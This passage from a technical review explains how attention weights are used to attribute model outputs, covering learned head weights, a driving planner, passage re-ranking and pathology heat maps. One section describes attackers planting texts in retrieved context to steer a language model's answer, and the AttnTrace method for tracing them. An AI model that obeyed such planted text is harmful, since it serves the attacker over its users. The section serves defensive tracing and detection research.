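3. Give each head a coefficient θₕ, which is the same for every text. The score of part i is τᵢ = Σₕ θₕaₕᵢ.
4. Predict the result of each ablation by adding up the scores of the parts that remain: f̂(v) = Σᵢ vᵢτᵢ, where vᵢ is 1 if part i remains and 0 if it is hidden.
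5. Adjust the coefficients until these predictions correlate as closely as possible with the recorded probabilities (on a logit scale, which stretches values near 0 and 1), over 2,000 texts.

The function f̂ is called a linear surrogate because it stands in for the language model under the assumption that the effects of the parts add up. Training begins with equal coefficients, which give plain averaged attention, and then adjusts them. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models tested, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so AT2 learns 1,024 coefficients for it.

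An invented example with two heads shows how the coefficients can change the ranking. Head 1 gives 0.7 of its attention to passage 212 and 0.1 to passage 40, while head 2 gives 0.1 to passage 212 and 0.9 to passage 40. Averaging the heads ranks passage 40 first, by 0.5 to 0.4. If the ablations show that head 1 predicts influence well and head 2 hardly does, their coefficients might be 2 and 0.1. Passage 212 then scores 2 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.41, and passage 40 scores 0.29.

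Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two measures of success. The top-k drop is the fall in the log-probability of the answer when someone removes the k highest-scoring parts:

top-k drop = log p(answer | full text) − log p(answer | text without the top k parts)

If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the drop in log-probability is ln 4, or about 1.39. This measure covers only the top-ranked parts. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores together. It uses many random ablations, predicts each result by summing the scores of the remaining parts, and computes the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual probabilities. Suppose three passages score 3, 1 and 0. Removing the third leaves a total of 4, removing the second leaves 3, and removing the first leaves 1. If the actual probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, their order matches that of the totals and the LDS is 1.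 If they are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.2, the LDS is 0.5.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated AT2 on news summaries, on questions about supplied documents, and on answers that a model gave after writing out its reasoning. By both measures, AT2 consistently did better than gradients and averaged attention. It did about as well as fitting a separate surrogate to each text with many ablations, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did quite poorly. Coefficients learned from general instruction-following data worked about as well as those learned from the task at hand, which is some evidence that they carry over to new kinds of text.

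Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model (2,000 texts with 32 ablations each). Fitting a separate surrogate for each text takes at least 32 runs per text to perform similarly, so if all runs use the same compute, AT2 uses less in total after about 2,000 texts. Once trained, AT2 scores a new text in less than half the time of one forward pass and about an eighth of the time of a backward pass, which gradients require. These times include recomputing the attention weights, which efficient software often doesn't store.

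Both measures, like the training signal, are based on removing inputs, so they can't reveal what ablation misses. Trinh and colleagues make this point about passages whose content the model already knows. In one experiment, Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead measured whether the model's answers were correct. They gave a model questions with several passages each, most of them irrelevant, and kept only the passages that AT2 scored highest. This improved the answers more than selecting passages by averaged attention or by 32 ablations per question.

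The coefficients show which heads are reliable for predicting influence, but not why. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found no consistent pattern in them. The large coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread more evenly across the layers of the other two models. A head might have a large coefficient because it copies facts into the answer, or because it attends to something that usually appears near such facts. In the second case, the coefficient could mislead on texts where the two don't appear together, and the user couldn't tell this from its value.

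AT2 also can't represent interactions, such as two passages that matter only together. Another limitation is that a model may attend to evidence for words it doesn't write. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it may attend to evidence for both, and some of the highlighted text would then support an answer it didn't give.

### Attention in a driving model

Driving scenes suit this kind of test because each object is a separate input. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, studied PlanT 2.0, an open transformer that plans the speed and path of a simulated car. It receives each nearby vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian as one token giving its position, heading and type. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, they removed the objects one at a time and calculated

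R = max(change in speed / 2.0 m/s, change in path / 1.5 m)

The change in path is the average distance between the points of the old and new paths. An object is relevant if R is greater than 1. The divisors account for small shifts in PlanT's plan when the same objects are listed in a different order; 99% of those shifts were no larger than the divisors. If removing a slow lorry raises the planned speed from 4 to 9 m/s, the lorry has an R of 2.5.

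Lusvarghi and Gozalvez combined the attention on each object into a score in three ways. They averaged the heads of the last layer, summed the weights of all 64 heads in the model, or used attention rollout. They then sorted the objects from highest score to lowest, divided each score by the next one down, and flagged every object up to and including the first whose ratio exceeded a threshold β.

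For example, scores of 0.30, 0.28, 0.16 and 0.12 give consecutive ratios of 1.07, 1.75 and 1.33. The rule flags the first two objects with β = 1.1 and none with β = 2.0.

The last layer alone had the lowest recall and the lowest precision at every threshold. Summing gave the best recall and rollout the better precision. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez explain that a sum can be high because of a few heads, which catches objects that matter only in one part of the model but also lets in stray peaks. Rollout favours objects that receive attention in layer after layer. These are the results for the sum, with recall at β = 1.1 and precision at β = 2.0, the thresholds where each was highest:

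| Measure | Single-lane straight road | Multi-lane straight road | Single-lane intersection | Multi-lane intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, one relevant object | 98.3% | 90.5% | 85.5% | 85.3% |
| Recall, two relevant objects | no such scenes | 48.6% | 48.1% | 47.6% |
| Precision, one object flagged | 27.9% | 25.1% | 52.0% | 50.9% |
| Precision, two objects flagged | 25.8% | 18.5% | 49.4% | 47.3% |

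The recall and precision shown for each road come from different thresholds, so no single setting of the filter achieves both. On a single-lane straight road, attention almost always finds the one object that matters, but even at the stricter threshold, nearly three quarters of the single objects it flags don't matter.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that this pattern may come from PlanT's training. PlanT learned by imitating a rule-based driver that sets its speed by the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead, so it may have learned to attend to that vehicle whether or not the vehicle currently affects the plan. On a single-lane road, the vehicle ahead is usually the only one that could affect the plan, so recall is high. But if it is driving fast enough, removing it doesn't change the plan, and flagging it lowers precision. At one intersection, attention singled out a vehicle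 ahead that was already leaving and missed another that was crossing the car's path.

This explanation fits the results, but testing it would require training PlanT on a different driver and checking whether the attention changes. If it is right, it supports the critics who want to know what causes a signal before relying on it. Someone who had measured recall only on single-lane roads would have expected 98% at intersections too, but could have predicted the trouble there if they had known how PlanT was trained.

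The drop in recall to about 48% with two relevant objects is harder to interpret, because some of the misses may be due to the cut-off and not to the attention scores. With β = 1.1, the rule stops at the first gap of more than 10%, which may come right after the top object even when the other relevant object is in second place. A filter that found exactly one of the two objects in every scene would have a recall of 50%. Flagging the top two objects in every such scene would show how many of the misses are due to the cut-off.

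Removing objects one at a time also has the weakness that Yuan and colleagues found in documents. If two pedestrians cross side by side, removing either one still leaves a reason to brake, so both may count as irrelevant. Flagging them then counts as an error. The noise threshold has a similar effect, since an object that changes the planned speed by 1.5 m/s counts as irrelevant. The true precision may therefore be somewhat higher than the table suggests.

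The original PlanT paper had reached a more favourable conclusion using a different test. In that test, a rule-based driver saw only the object to which PlanT gave the most attention, and the measure was whether the driver avoided collisions. This shows whether attention finds a dangerous object, but that object may not be the one that changed PlanT's own plan.

### When raw, combined and calibrated signals track influence

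Attention from a single layer is the weakest guide to which inputs change the output. In PlanT, it did worse than both ways of combining layers, and the 2019 tests on recurrent networks found that attention agreed only modestly with leave-one-out.

Combining heads and layers can work well, but how well depends on the model. In *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this on models that accept text, images, audio and video. They scored parts of the input by averaging the attention of all heads in the last third of the layers, and also trained a version with learned head weights, much like AT2. They then hid the highest-scoring parts, replacing each with a placeholder of the same length, such as black frames, silence or blank tokens, so that everything after it kept its position. The table shows how much further the log-probability of the model's response fell, per token, than when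 they hid the same number of random parts.

| Model and method | Video | Audio | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, leave-one-out | 0.016 | 0.100 | 0.368 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, averaged attention | 0.016 | 0.077 | 0.351 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, learned weights | 0.014 | 0.081 | 0.374 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5, averaged attention | 0.024 | 0.136 | 0.105 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5, learned weights | 0.067 | 0.169 | 0.432 |

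On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the plain average had 77% to 96% of the effect of leave-one-out without any extra runs, and learning the weights added little, but Yan and colleagues had chosen their settings on that model. On MiniCPM-o 4.5, the same average still did better than chance, but learned weights had about four times the effect on documents. Cohen-Wang and colleagues saw a similar contrast between models, with averaged attention doing especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini. A user can't tell which case applies from a model's size or the look of its heat maps.

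The effects on video were small for every method, including leave-one-out. Yan and colleagues attribute this to neighbouring seconds showing much the same thing, which would be another case of the problem of copies.

Calibrated attention has the best record of the three because it is fitted to the quantity it is meant to predict. The calibration is specific to one model, so a bank that changes its model has to repeat it, or at least check it. Checking takes much less compute than training. The bank could take 50 files, ablate each one 32 times and compute the LDS, which takes 1,600 runs. If plain averaged attention already does well, the bank doesn't need the learned coefficients.

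A good average over 50 files doesn't rule out an error on any one passage. If the bank wants to say that the model's "yes" depended on passage 212, it can delete that passage, along with any others that state the same fact, and run the model again to see whether the answer changes. No attention score is a better test, and checking a single passage this way takes one more run.

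## Using attention to find passages worth reading in long texts

Deleting a passage and rerunning the model shows whether the passage influenced the answer, but not whether it is relevant to the question. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou et al., 2025) describes how Google's AI search summaries suggested adding glue to pizza sauce when a user asked about cheese that would not stick. The search results given to the model included a joke comment from Reddit, which influenced the answer but was useless for cooking. A page of good advice that the model ignored would be relevant but have no influence.

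The loan reviewer may want either kind of passage. The reviewer needs the ten passages that bear on the breach, including any waivers the model overlooked, to learn what the file contains. Explaining the model's "yes" answer requires the passages that led to it.

Attention can help with both tasks because researchers can choose which tokens to measure it from. Attention from the answer's tokens suggests which passages influenced the answer, while attention from the question's tokens suggests which passages are relevant. Researchers can measure the latter before the model has written anything.

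### Tracing an output to a planted text

Influence is easiest to test when the cause is known because someone planted it. Attackers sometimes hide text in a document to make a language model give the output they want, and an investigator then has to find that text among many harmless passages. *AttnTrace*, from the same Pennsylvania State University group as TracLLM, describes a way to find this text with attention weights.

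The group's baseline is a plain average. For each token i of a passage C, let aᵢ be the attention it receives from the tokens of the answer, averaged over those tokens and over all heads and layers. The passage's score is then

score(C) = (1/|C|) Σ aᵢ, summed over all tokens i in C

where |C| is the number of tokens in the passage. This works poorly when only a few tokens carry the signal. Suppose one token in a 100-token passage receives 0.05 and the other 99 receive 0.0001 each. The passage averages about 0.0006. A second passage in which every token receives 0.0007 averages 0.0007 and ranks higher, although nothing in it stands out.

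AttnTrace therefore averages only the K tokens with the most attention, with K = 5 by default:

e(C) = (1/K) Σ aᵢ, summed over the top K tokens in C

The first passage now scores (0.05 + 4 × 0.0001)/5, or about 0.01, and the second still scores 0.0007. In the group's tests, values of K between 5 and 10 worked best.

The tokens with the most attention are often full stops and other delimiters, which also act as attention sinks. The group suspects that the model gathers information about a sentence at these tokens. If so, removing punctuation from a heat map to make it easier to read could discard the useful part.

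### When several texts compete for attention

A second problem arises when several texts could each have produced the output. If m tokens have identical key vectors, a head must give them equal weights, so none can receive more than 1/m. With five such tokens, the limit is 0.2. *AttnTrace* calls this dispersion and proves a more general bound for keys that are only similar:

largest weight ≤ 1 / (1 + (m − 1)·exp(−‖q‖·√(2mλ/d)))

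Here ‖q‖ is the length of the query vector, d is the number of entries in a key, and λ is the variance of the m keys in the direction where they differ most. If the keys are identical, λ = 0 and the bound is again 1/m. As the keys spread out, the bound rises towards 1 and stops being informative. The group also tested the effect directly by planting more texts while keeping the total length fixed, and the largest weight on any planted token fell steadily.

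The remedy is to score random subsets of the texts. AttnTrace draws 40% of them, computes e(C) for each text drawn, and repeats this B = 30 times:

final score(C) = (1/B) Σ e_b(C), summed over the samples b that contain C

Suppose 5 of 50 texts are planted and each sample contains 20 texts. Samples that include a particular planted text also include about 1.6 of the other four on average, and 13% of these samples include none of the others. If each planted text has one token with the same key, the upper limit on the attention weight of the token in that particular text averages about 0.47 across these samples, compared with 0.2 when all five planted texts are present.

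One weakness of the formula is that it divides by all 30 samples, not by the number that contain the passage. Each passage appears in 12 samples on average, but if one happens to appear in 15 and another in 9, the first will score higher even when both receive the same attention each time they appear.

### How often tracing succeeds

The AttnTrace paper compared its method with others in two kinds of test. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, the model read 50 retrieved texts per question, including five planted to produce a wrong answer. On MuSiQue, a planted instruction appeared five times in a context of about 11,000 words, split into 100-word segments. Each method selected five texts as most responsible for the model's output.

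| Method | HotpotQA, precision and recall | HotpotQA, seconds | MuSiQue, precision | MuSiQue, recall | MuSiQue, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.27 | 27.1 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192.1 |
| Averaged attention | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 2.1 |
| AT2 (learned head weights) | 0.66 | 1.5 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 2.6 |
| Each text on its own | 0.77 | 2.1 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4.2 |
| TracLLM | 0.80 | 135.3 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 403.7 |
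| AttnTrace | 0.95 | 8.1 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 21.7 |

Precision equals recall on HotpotQA because there were five texts to find and five guesses. On MuSiQue, some planted instructions spanned two segments, so there were more than five segments to find, and even five correct guesses could not have reached a recall of 1. Leave-one-out did worst because removing one planted text leaves four others that produce the same output.

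TracLLM also works by changing the input, but it tests passages in groups. To find five influential passages in the loan file, it would divide the 400 passages into ten groups of 40 and score each group by how much it raises the probability of the answer. It would then discard the five lowest-scoring groups, split each remaining group in half, and repeat until five single passages remained. This takes about seven rounds, and scoring a group can take many runs of the model, which explains the long times in the table.

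AttnTrace was more accurate than TracLLM on HotpotQA and took about 8 seconds instead of 135. On MuSiQue it had only a small lead over a much simpler method, which gives the model each text on its own and measures how likely the model then is to produce the output. This method doesn't use attention, and it reached a precision of 0.94 in 4.2 seconds. It fails when texts work only in combination. For example, neither "Alice is taller than Bob" nor "Bob is taller than Charlie" alone shows that Alice is taller than Charlie. When the Penn State group planted pairs of texts that worked only together, AttnTrace had a recall of 0.98 to 0.99.

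AttnTrace also worked on outputs from models whose attention weights are private. In a test on GPT-5, it used the attention of an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same texts and answers to score each segment. Removing the five highest-scoring segments cut the share of GPT-5's outputs containing the planted answer from 60% to zero. Llama's attention weights played no part in GPT-5's computation, so they can't faithfully explain it. The method presumably still worked because text that steers one model tends to steer the other.

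A method that always returns five texts will also return five from a harmless file, so someone still has to judge whether they are malicious. The group tried using existing detectors of planted instructions for this. One of them, DataSentinel, had not been trained on long texts and flagged every harmless one as malicious. When it read only the three segments that AttnTrace ranked highest, it flagged 6% of the harmless texts and missed between 0% and 21% of the malicious ones, depending on the kind of attack. For a second detector, AttentionTracker, false alarms fell from 13% to 6% and misses on the most basic attack fell from 64% to 21%. In both cases attention was used only to select what the detector read, much as it is used to select what the loan reviewer reads.

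### Ranking passages by relevance to a question

Search engines usually work in two stages. A fast method such as BM25, which scores documents by the query words they contain, selects a few dozen or a few hundred candidates, and a slower re-ranker puts them in a better order. Chen, Gutierrez and Su showed in *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers* (2024) that a language model's attention can be used to re-rank these candidates without special training.

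Their method, in-context re-ranking, puts all the candidates into one prompt with the query at the end, because tokens can attend only to earlier positions. The score of a document d is the attention that its tokens receive from the tokens of the query q, added up over all heads:

s(d) = (1/|q|) Σ (attention from query token t to document token j), summed over all heads, all t in q and all j in d

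Long documents and punctuation attract attention whatever the query is. To correct for this, the method runs the model again with "N/A" in place of the query and subtracts the second set of scores from the first. Suppose a long appendix in the loan file scores 0.020 with the real question and 0.018 with "N/A", while the lease footnote scores 0.009 and 0.002. Subtracting leaves 0.002 for the appendix and 0.007 for the footnote, so the footnote now ranks higher. The procedure needs only two forward passes, as *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) notes, while a model that writes out its ranking has to generate it token by token.

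The subtraction removes only part of the bias. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, collected more than 4,000 cases in which the relevant document was at most a fifth as long as the longest irrelevant one. With attention from all heads of Mistral 7B, the relevant document outscored the long one in 27% of cases before the subtraction and in 57% after it.

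Attention also favours words that a document shares with the query. Tian, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *ReAttn*, reduce this effect by giving such words less weight the more candidates contain them:

w = log((N + 1)/(n + 1)) / log(N + 1)

N is the number of candidates and n is the number that contain the word. If the reviewer's question contains "loan", which appears in all 400 passages, and "lease", which appears in 9, attention on "loan" gets a weight of 0 and attention on "lease" gets 0.62. ReAttn then slightly raises the scores of documents whose attention is spread over many tokens and lowers the scores of those whose attention falls on a few.

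Most of these studies report a measure called nDCG@10. Each relevant document in the top ten earns 1/log₂(position + 1), and the total is divided by the best total possible. If there is only one relevant document, it scores 100 in first place, 63 in second, 29 in tenth and 0 below that. (With graded relevance, better documents earn more.)

On BEIR, a collection of search tests in fields such as medicine, finance and fact-checking, the keyword-matching method BM25 averages 38.4. Re-ranking its top 200 documents by the attention of all heads in Llama 3.1 8B raises the average to 48.5, and adding ReAttn raises it to 49.3, so most of the improvement over BM25 comes from the attention itself. But MSMARCO-MiniLM, a conventional re-ranker trained on labelled searches, reaches 48.0, so a bank that only wants relevant passages could get similar results without access to a model's internals.

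### Selecting and training heads

Adding up the attention from all heads mixes useful signals with noise. Earlier work had identified retrieval heads, which copy words from a long text into the answer and make up less than 5% of all heads, according to *DySCO* (2026). In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that attend from a question to the passages that help answer it, whether or not the model copies their words. They needed only 70 example questions with known relevant passages to find these heads.

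To check that the model uses these query-focused (QR) heads, researchers disabled the top 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, about 3% of its attention heads. The model then almost completely failed to retrieve a sentence hidden in a long text. Disabling the top 32 copying heads did much less damage, and only eight heads were in both groups. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) reports a similar result for models that read images of pages. In those models, a small set of heads attends from the question to the evidence, and the model needs that attention to use the evidence.

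Zhang and colleagues also tested the QR heads on LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories, which resembles the reviewer's task more closely than web search does. The ten highest-scoring passages contained 91.8% of the relevant ones, compared with 85.3% with all heads and 67.5% with BM25. When Llama 3.1 8B answered from the top five passages instead of the whole history, its score rose from 46.5 to 59.5. Good retrieval did not always improve the answers, though. On a test of claims about books, the smaller Llama 3.2 3B scored 24.4 with the top five passages and 25.2 with the full text, although those five contained 94.6% of the relevant passages.

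Tran and colleagues criticise this way of choosing heads because it rewards attention to the relevant document even when a head attends just as strongly to irrelevant ones. Their contrastive retrieval (CoRe) heads are those with the highest average value of

exp(s⁺/t) / (exp(s⁺/t) + Σ exp(s⁻/t))

where s⁺ is the head's score for the relevant document, the sum runs over the scores s⁻ of the irrelevant ones, and t controls how much small differences count. Suppose one head gives 0.30 to the relevant document and 0.29 to a decoy, while another gives 0.10 and 0.01. The QR method prefers the first head. With t = 0.1, the contrastive values are 0.52 and 0.71, so the second head wins.

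Tran and colleagues used eight CoRe heads, fewer than 1% of the total, to re-rank the top 40 documents from a stronger first-stage search engine that already scored 49.1 on BEIR. Scores rose to between 50.9 and 52.4, depending on the model. With Mistral 7B, re-ranking by attention from all heads lowered the score to 47.9. The CoRe heads also made results worse on some tests. On Climate-FEVER, which checks claims about the climate, the score fell from 30.3 to between 21.0 and 24.5. Tran and colleagues partly blame their use of one prompt for every task. Because the CoRe heads lie mostly in the middle layers, the researchers could skip the last half of the model with almost no loss in ranking quality, which reduced memory use by about 40% and running time by about 20%.

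Other researchers train the attention itself. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HeadRank*, found that documents in the middle of a long list receive nearly identical scores. They trained selected heads on pairs of documents with adjacent relevance grades, drawn from only 211 queries. On 11 search tests with Qwen3-4B, HeadRank averaged 46.7, compared with 44.9 when the same model wrote out its ranking. HeadRank uses only the first 24 of the model's 36 layers and can't produce a malformed ranking. Written rankings were malformed for 4% of queries with this model and 23% with the smallest one.

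*Re3Rank* (Yan, Murawaki and colleagues, 2026) measures attention from written reasoning instead of from the question, because a question often leaves out the intermediate facts needed to recognise its evidence. The system first writes up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning about the question and the candidates, then scores the candidates by the attention they receive from that reasoning, using just two heads. After training on 38,000 questions, the 4-billion-parameter version averaged 82.2 on nine tests, 3.1 points above the best competitor and 12 points above the first-stage ranking. These tests differ from BEIR, so the scores aren't comparable with those above. Writing the reasoning takes time, which reduces attention's speed advantage.

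### Whether the best heads carry over to other tasks

A bank can download a list of heads if the same ones work everywhere, but otherwise it has to find its own. Tran and colleagues report encouraging results from selecting heads separately using general web questions, biomedical and scientific texts, financial questions and fact-checking claims. The set from web questions shared at least six of its eight heads with each of the other sets, and the average BEIR score varied by at most 0.3 points across the sets.

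*Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking* (Tian, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results. QR heads did better on some datasets and CoRe heads on others, and with two Llama models, using only the CoRe heads did worse on BEIR than using all heads. The table compares average nDCG@10 across three studies.

| Study | Tests | Model | Documents re-ranked | All heads | QR heads | CoRe heads |
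|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | BEIR, 15 datasets | Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 50.2 | 51.3 | 52.1 |
| Tian and colleagues | BEIR, 11 datasets | Llama 3.1 8B | 200 | 48.5 | 50.0 | 47.5 |
| Tian and colleagues | BRIGHT, questions that require reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 16.2 | 18.1 | 19.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | 11 search tests | Qwen3-4B | 40 | 40.1 | 44.7 | 44.3 |

QR heads beat the full set of heads in every row, while CoRe heads range from best to worst. The studies used different datasets, first-stage search engines and list lengths, any of which could matter. List length alone is unlikely to explain the variation, because Tran and colleagues found that their heads' lead on Llama 3.1 8B grew as lists got longer. Each team was also promoting its own method, and each found that its method did best.

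Tian and colleagues' solution, RouteHead, selects heads separately for each query. For each training query, they searched a pool of strong heads for the combination of up to eight that gave the best ranking, then trained a small network to predict that combination from the query. RouteHead averaged 50.5 on BEIR and 19.8 on BRIGHT with Llama 3.1 8B, the best of the attention methods they compared. But it often did worse than the fixed CoRe heads on coding and mathematics questions, possibly because they had trained the network on ordinary web searches.

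The useful heads may even change within a single answer. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) reports that different heads retrieve information from one generated token to the next, and that other heads can't replace the ones active at a given step. AT2's learned head weights also seem to transfer only partly between tasks. In the tracing tests, they did better than a plain average on MuSiQue but worse on HotpotQA, which the Penn State group attributes partly to important heads differing between tasks.

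To find its own heads, the bank would need only about 100 questions with one known relevant passage each, plus some irrelevant passages for contrast. When Tran and colleagues drew two separate samples of 100 questions, the resulting sets shared 6.5 of 8 heads on average. Measuring recall precisely takes more labelled data.

### What the rankings leave unexplained

These methods find relevant or influential passages much more often than keyword search or plain leave-one-out, but some of them use opposite rules. AttnTrace counts only the few most attended tokens in a passage, while ReAttn lowers a document's score when its attention falls on only a few tokens. Each rule improves results on its own task. AttnTrace measures attention from the answer and ReAttn measures it from the question, but nobody has shown that this difference explains why opposite rules work. The researchers kept the rules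 mainly because they raised scores.

Disabling the QR heads shows that the model needs them to retrieve information, which is stronger evidence than a heat map. But it doesn't show what they respond to in a particular passage. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a similar gap for models trained to re-rank. Earlier studies found that such models encode familiar search signals, such as how often a query word appears, but did not establish how training produces this behaviour or which attention components are responsible.

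An example from *HeadRank* shows how easy it is to fill this gap with a plausible story. For the false claim that Laura Bush is Jeb Bush's mother, attention from all heads ranked first an article about a dog that had belonged to Laura Bush and her husband. HeadRank ranked the article on Jeb Bush first, with strong attention on the words "second son of". Wang and colleagues concluded that the trained heads track grammatical relations instead of matching words. The weights show only where the attention went, so this is the same kind of inference that Jain and Wallace questioned in 2019. A direct test would replace "second son of" with another phrase of the same length and check whether the article loses its place. The result would matter to the bank, because heads that only match words would find fewer relevant passages in files worded differently, such as those of the lender it bought.

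## Using attention to find regions worth examining in images

Researchers can compare a heat map with an expert's outline of a tumour or a scratch in the same image. Two studies from 2026 made this comparison and got opposite results. In one, a model highlighted brain tumour tissue for genetic testing, and the highlighted regions mostly matched a specialist's judgement. In the other, a model could distinguish defective factory products from good ones, but its attention was lower on the defects than on most of the rest of the photo.

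### How a slide classifier weights its patches

Pathologists diagnose many cancers from stained slices of tissue. The scan of one slide can measure 100,000 by 100,000 pixels, which is too large to feed directly into a vision model (Afonso, Bhawsar and colleagues, 2024, *Multiple Instance Learning for WSI*). Software therefore cuts the scan into patches. Hospitals usually record a diagnosis for the whole slide or patient, and outlining tumours by hand is slow and expensive.

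Multiple instance learning trains a model using only the slide's label. In its standard form, a slide is positive if at least one patch is positive, but the model never learns which one. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, used attention to combine the patches. A network turns each patch k into a vector hₖ, and the model then computes

aₖ = exp(w·tanh(Vhₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(w·tanh(Vhⱼ))

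z = Σ aₖhₖ

V is a learned matrix, w is a learned vector, and tanh maps each number to between −1 and 1. A final classifier converts z into a prediction for the slide. The vector z is the same kind of weighted average that Jain and Wallace studied in text classifiers, so the weights again have no sign. Ilse and colleagues suggested using the weights to show doctors regions of interest, but described them as only a proxy for scoring each patch.

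The weights add up to 1 even on a healthy slide. If three patches have scores of 3, 1 and 0 before softmax, their weights are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. On a healthy slide the scores might be 0.2, 0 and 0, which gives nearly equal weights of 0.38, 0.31 and 0.31. But software often rescales each slide's weights so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and the first patch then looks equally bright on both slides. *DTFD-MIL* (2022), which rescaled weights this way, reports strong false alarms in the attention maps of tumour-free slides. Most of these false alarms disappeared when the researchers computed a class probability for each patch instead.

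*Closing the gap in the clinical adoption of computational pathology* (Angeloni, Rizzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at an Italian hospital that ranks a slide's patches by attention, then draws nine dots on each patch in the top tenth and fewer on the rest. Here too, every slide has some heavily dotted patches, whether or not it contains anything unusual.

### Choosing tumour tissue for genetic testing

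Gliomas are brain tumours that often spread into the tissue around them. When laboratories test a tumour's DNA, they take tissue from only one region, often with a punch 1 to 3 mm wide. If that tissue contains too few tumour cells, the test can miss a mutation or give an unreadable result.

In *AI-based selection of tumor regions for genomic profiling in neuropathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) trained a model to choose which tumour region to profile. Two trainee neuropathologists quickly marked tumour on 250 slides, one per patient, without trying to mark all of it. For each slide, the patches inside the marks formed a positive group and the rest formed a negative one. The marks gave the model rough information about where the tumour was, which a slide label alone would not provide.

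The trained model made a heat map by classifying the patches one by one. The study is therefore good evidence for training with attention, but weaker evidence for reading the attention weights themselves.

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues compared the maps with detailed outlines on 18 slides from outside the training set, using the Dice score:

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

A is the area the model selected, B is the outlined area, and A ∩ B is their overlap. Identical areas score 1, and areas that don't overlap score 0. If the model selects 100 patches, the outline contains 100, and 74 are in both, the score is 0.74. The mean score was 0.743 for solid tumour and 0.764 when the outlines also included areas with more thinly spread tumour cells. The abstract describes this as a prospective evaluation, while the main text describes validation on external slides.

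Whether a Dice score of 0.743 is good depends on how much of the tissue is tumour. If tumour fills 59% of a slide's tissue, selecting all the tissue also scores 0.74. The laboratory needs one good spot, but Dice measures how closely the map matches the whole tumour. A map that covered a third of the tumour and nothing else would score only 0.5, even though it would serve the laboratory well.

A neuropathologist on the team, Lukas Friedrich, also rated the maps for all the external cases. In 60% of cases the map highlighted only tumour, in 35% mostly tumour, and in 5% about half tumour and half other tissue. These ratings suggest that the model was not just selecting everything. However, Friedrich was one of the two people who had marked the training slides, so an independent rater might have rated the maps less favourably.

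The most direct test used four more patients. For each, the laboratory analysed one punch from a region the model had selected and one from a region it had rejected. All four selected punches gave a correct tumour classification and a high-quality profile. Among the rejected punches, one gave no usable classification score, two gave lower-quality profiles and one did equally well. The test measures what the laboratory cares about, but with only four cases, a method that fails 40% of the time would still succeed in all of them about 13% of the time.

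### Whether heat maps of slides are faithful

A laboratory can use an attention map to choose where to punch tissue even if the map doesn't accurately show what the model relied on. But researchers also use these maps to check that a model relies on tumour tissue and to look for new signs of disease, and both of those uses require an accurate map.

Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* across 60 settings, which combined ten datasets, two patch encoders and three kinds of model. They used the same kind of removal test as You and colleagues, but with patches instead of words. The gap between the two removal orders, called symmetric relevance gain (SRG), is

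SRG = average output, lowest removed first − average output, highest removed first

If the output averages 0.8 in the first case and 0.3 in the second, the SRG is 0.5. A random ranking has an average SRG of about zero. Removing patches is a cleaner test than removal is in text, because these models accept any number of patches and a slide with fewer patches is still a normal input.

Attention maps often did little better than random rankings. Relevance propagation, integrated gradients, and giving the model each patch on its own were clearly better. The single-patch method had the best average rank, 1.8 out of 7, while attention and two simple gradient methods averaged between 4.4 and 5.9. Attention was more competitive in classification than in predicting survival or a continuous quantity such as gene activity. Attention weights can't separate signs of high risk from signs of low risk, which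 a survival map has to do.

More faithful maps also matched measured gene activity better. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues trained models to predict a gene's total activity in a region of breast cancer tissue, then compared the maps with measurements of the gene's activity in each patch. For the gene FASN, the three better methods had correlations of 0.54 to 0.78 with the measurements on three of four slides, while attention had lower correlations.

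An attention map can also highlight tumours that don't affect the model's predictions. Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers*, pasted a blue square into every tumour-free slide in a breast cancer dataset to imitate a pathologist's pen mark. A model trained on this dataset classified the test set perfectly, and its attention highlighted the tumours. But removing the tumours did not change its predictions, because they depended only on whether the blue square was present. A pathologist could have used the attention map to find tumours, but would have been wrong to conclude that the model recognised them.

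Removing tissue also exposed a problem in a model trained without the squares. It too had classified the test set perfectly, but it still classified 27% of the positive slides as cancerous after Kaczmarzyk and colleagues removed all the outlined tumour. When they also removed about 1 mm of surrounding tissue, the proportion fell to 12%, which suggests that the model partly relied on changes around the tumour.

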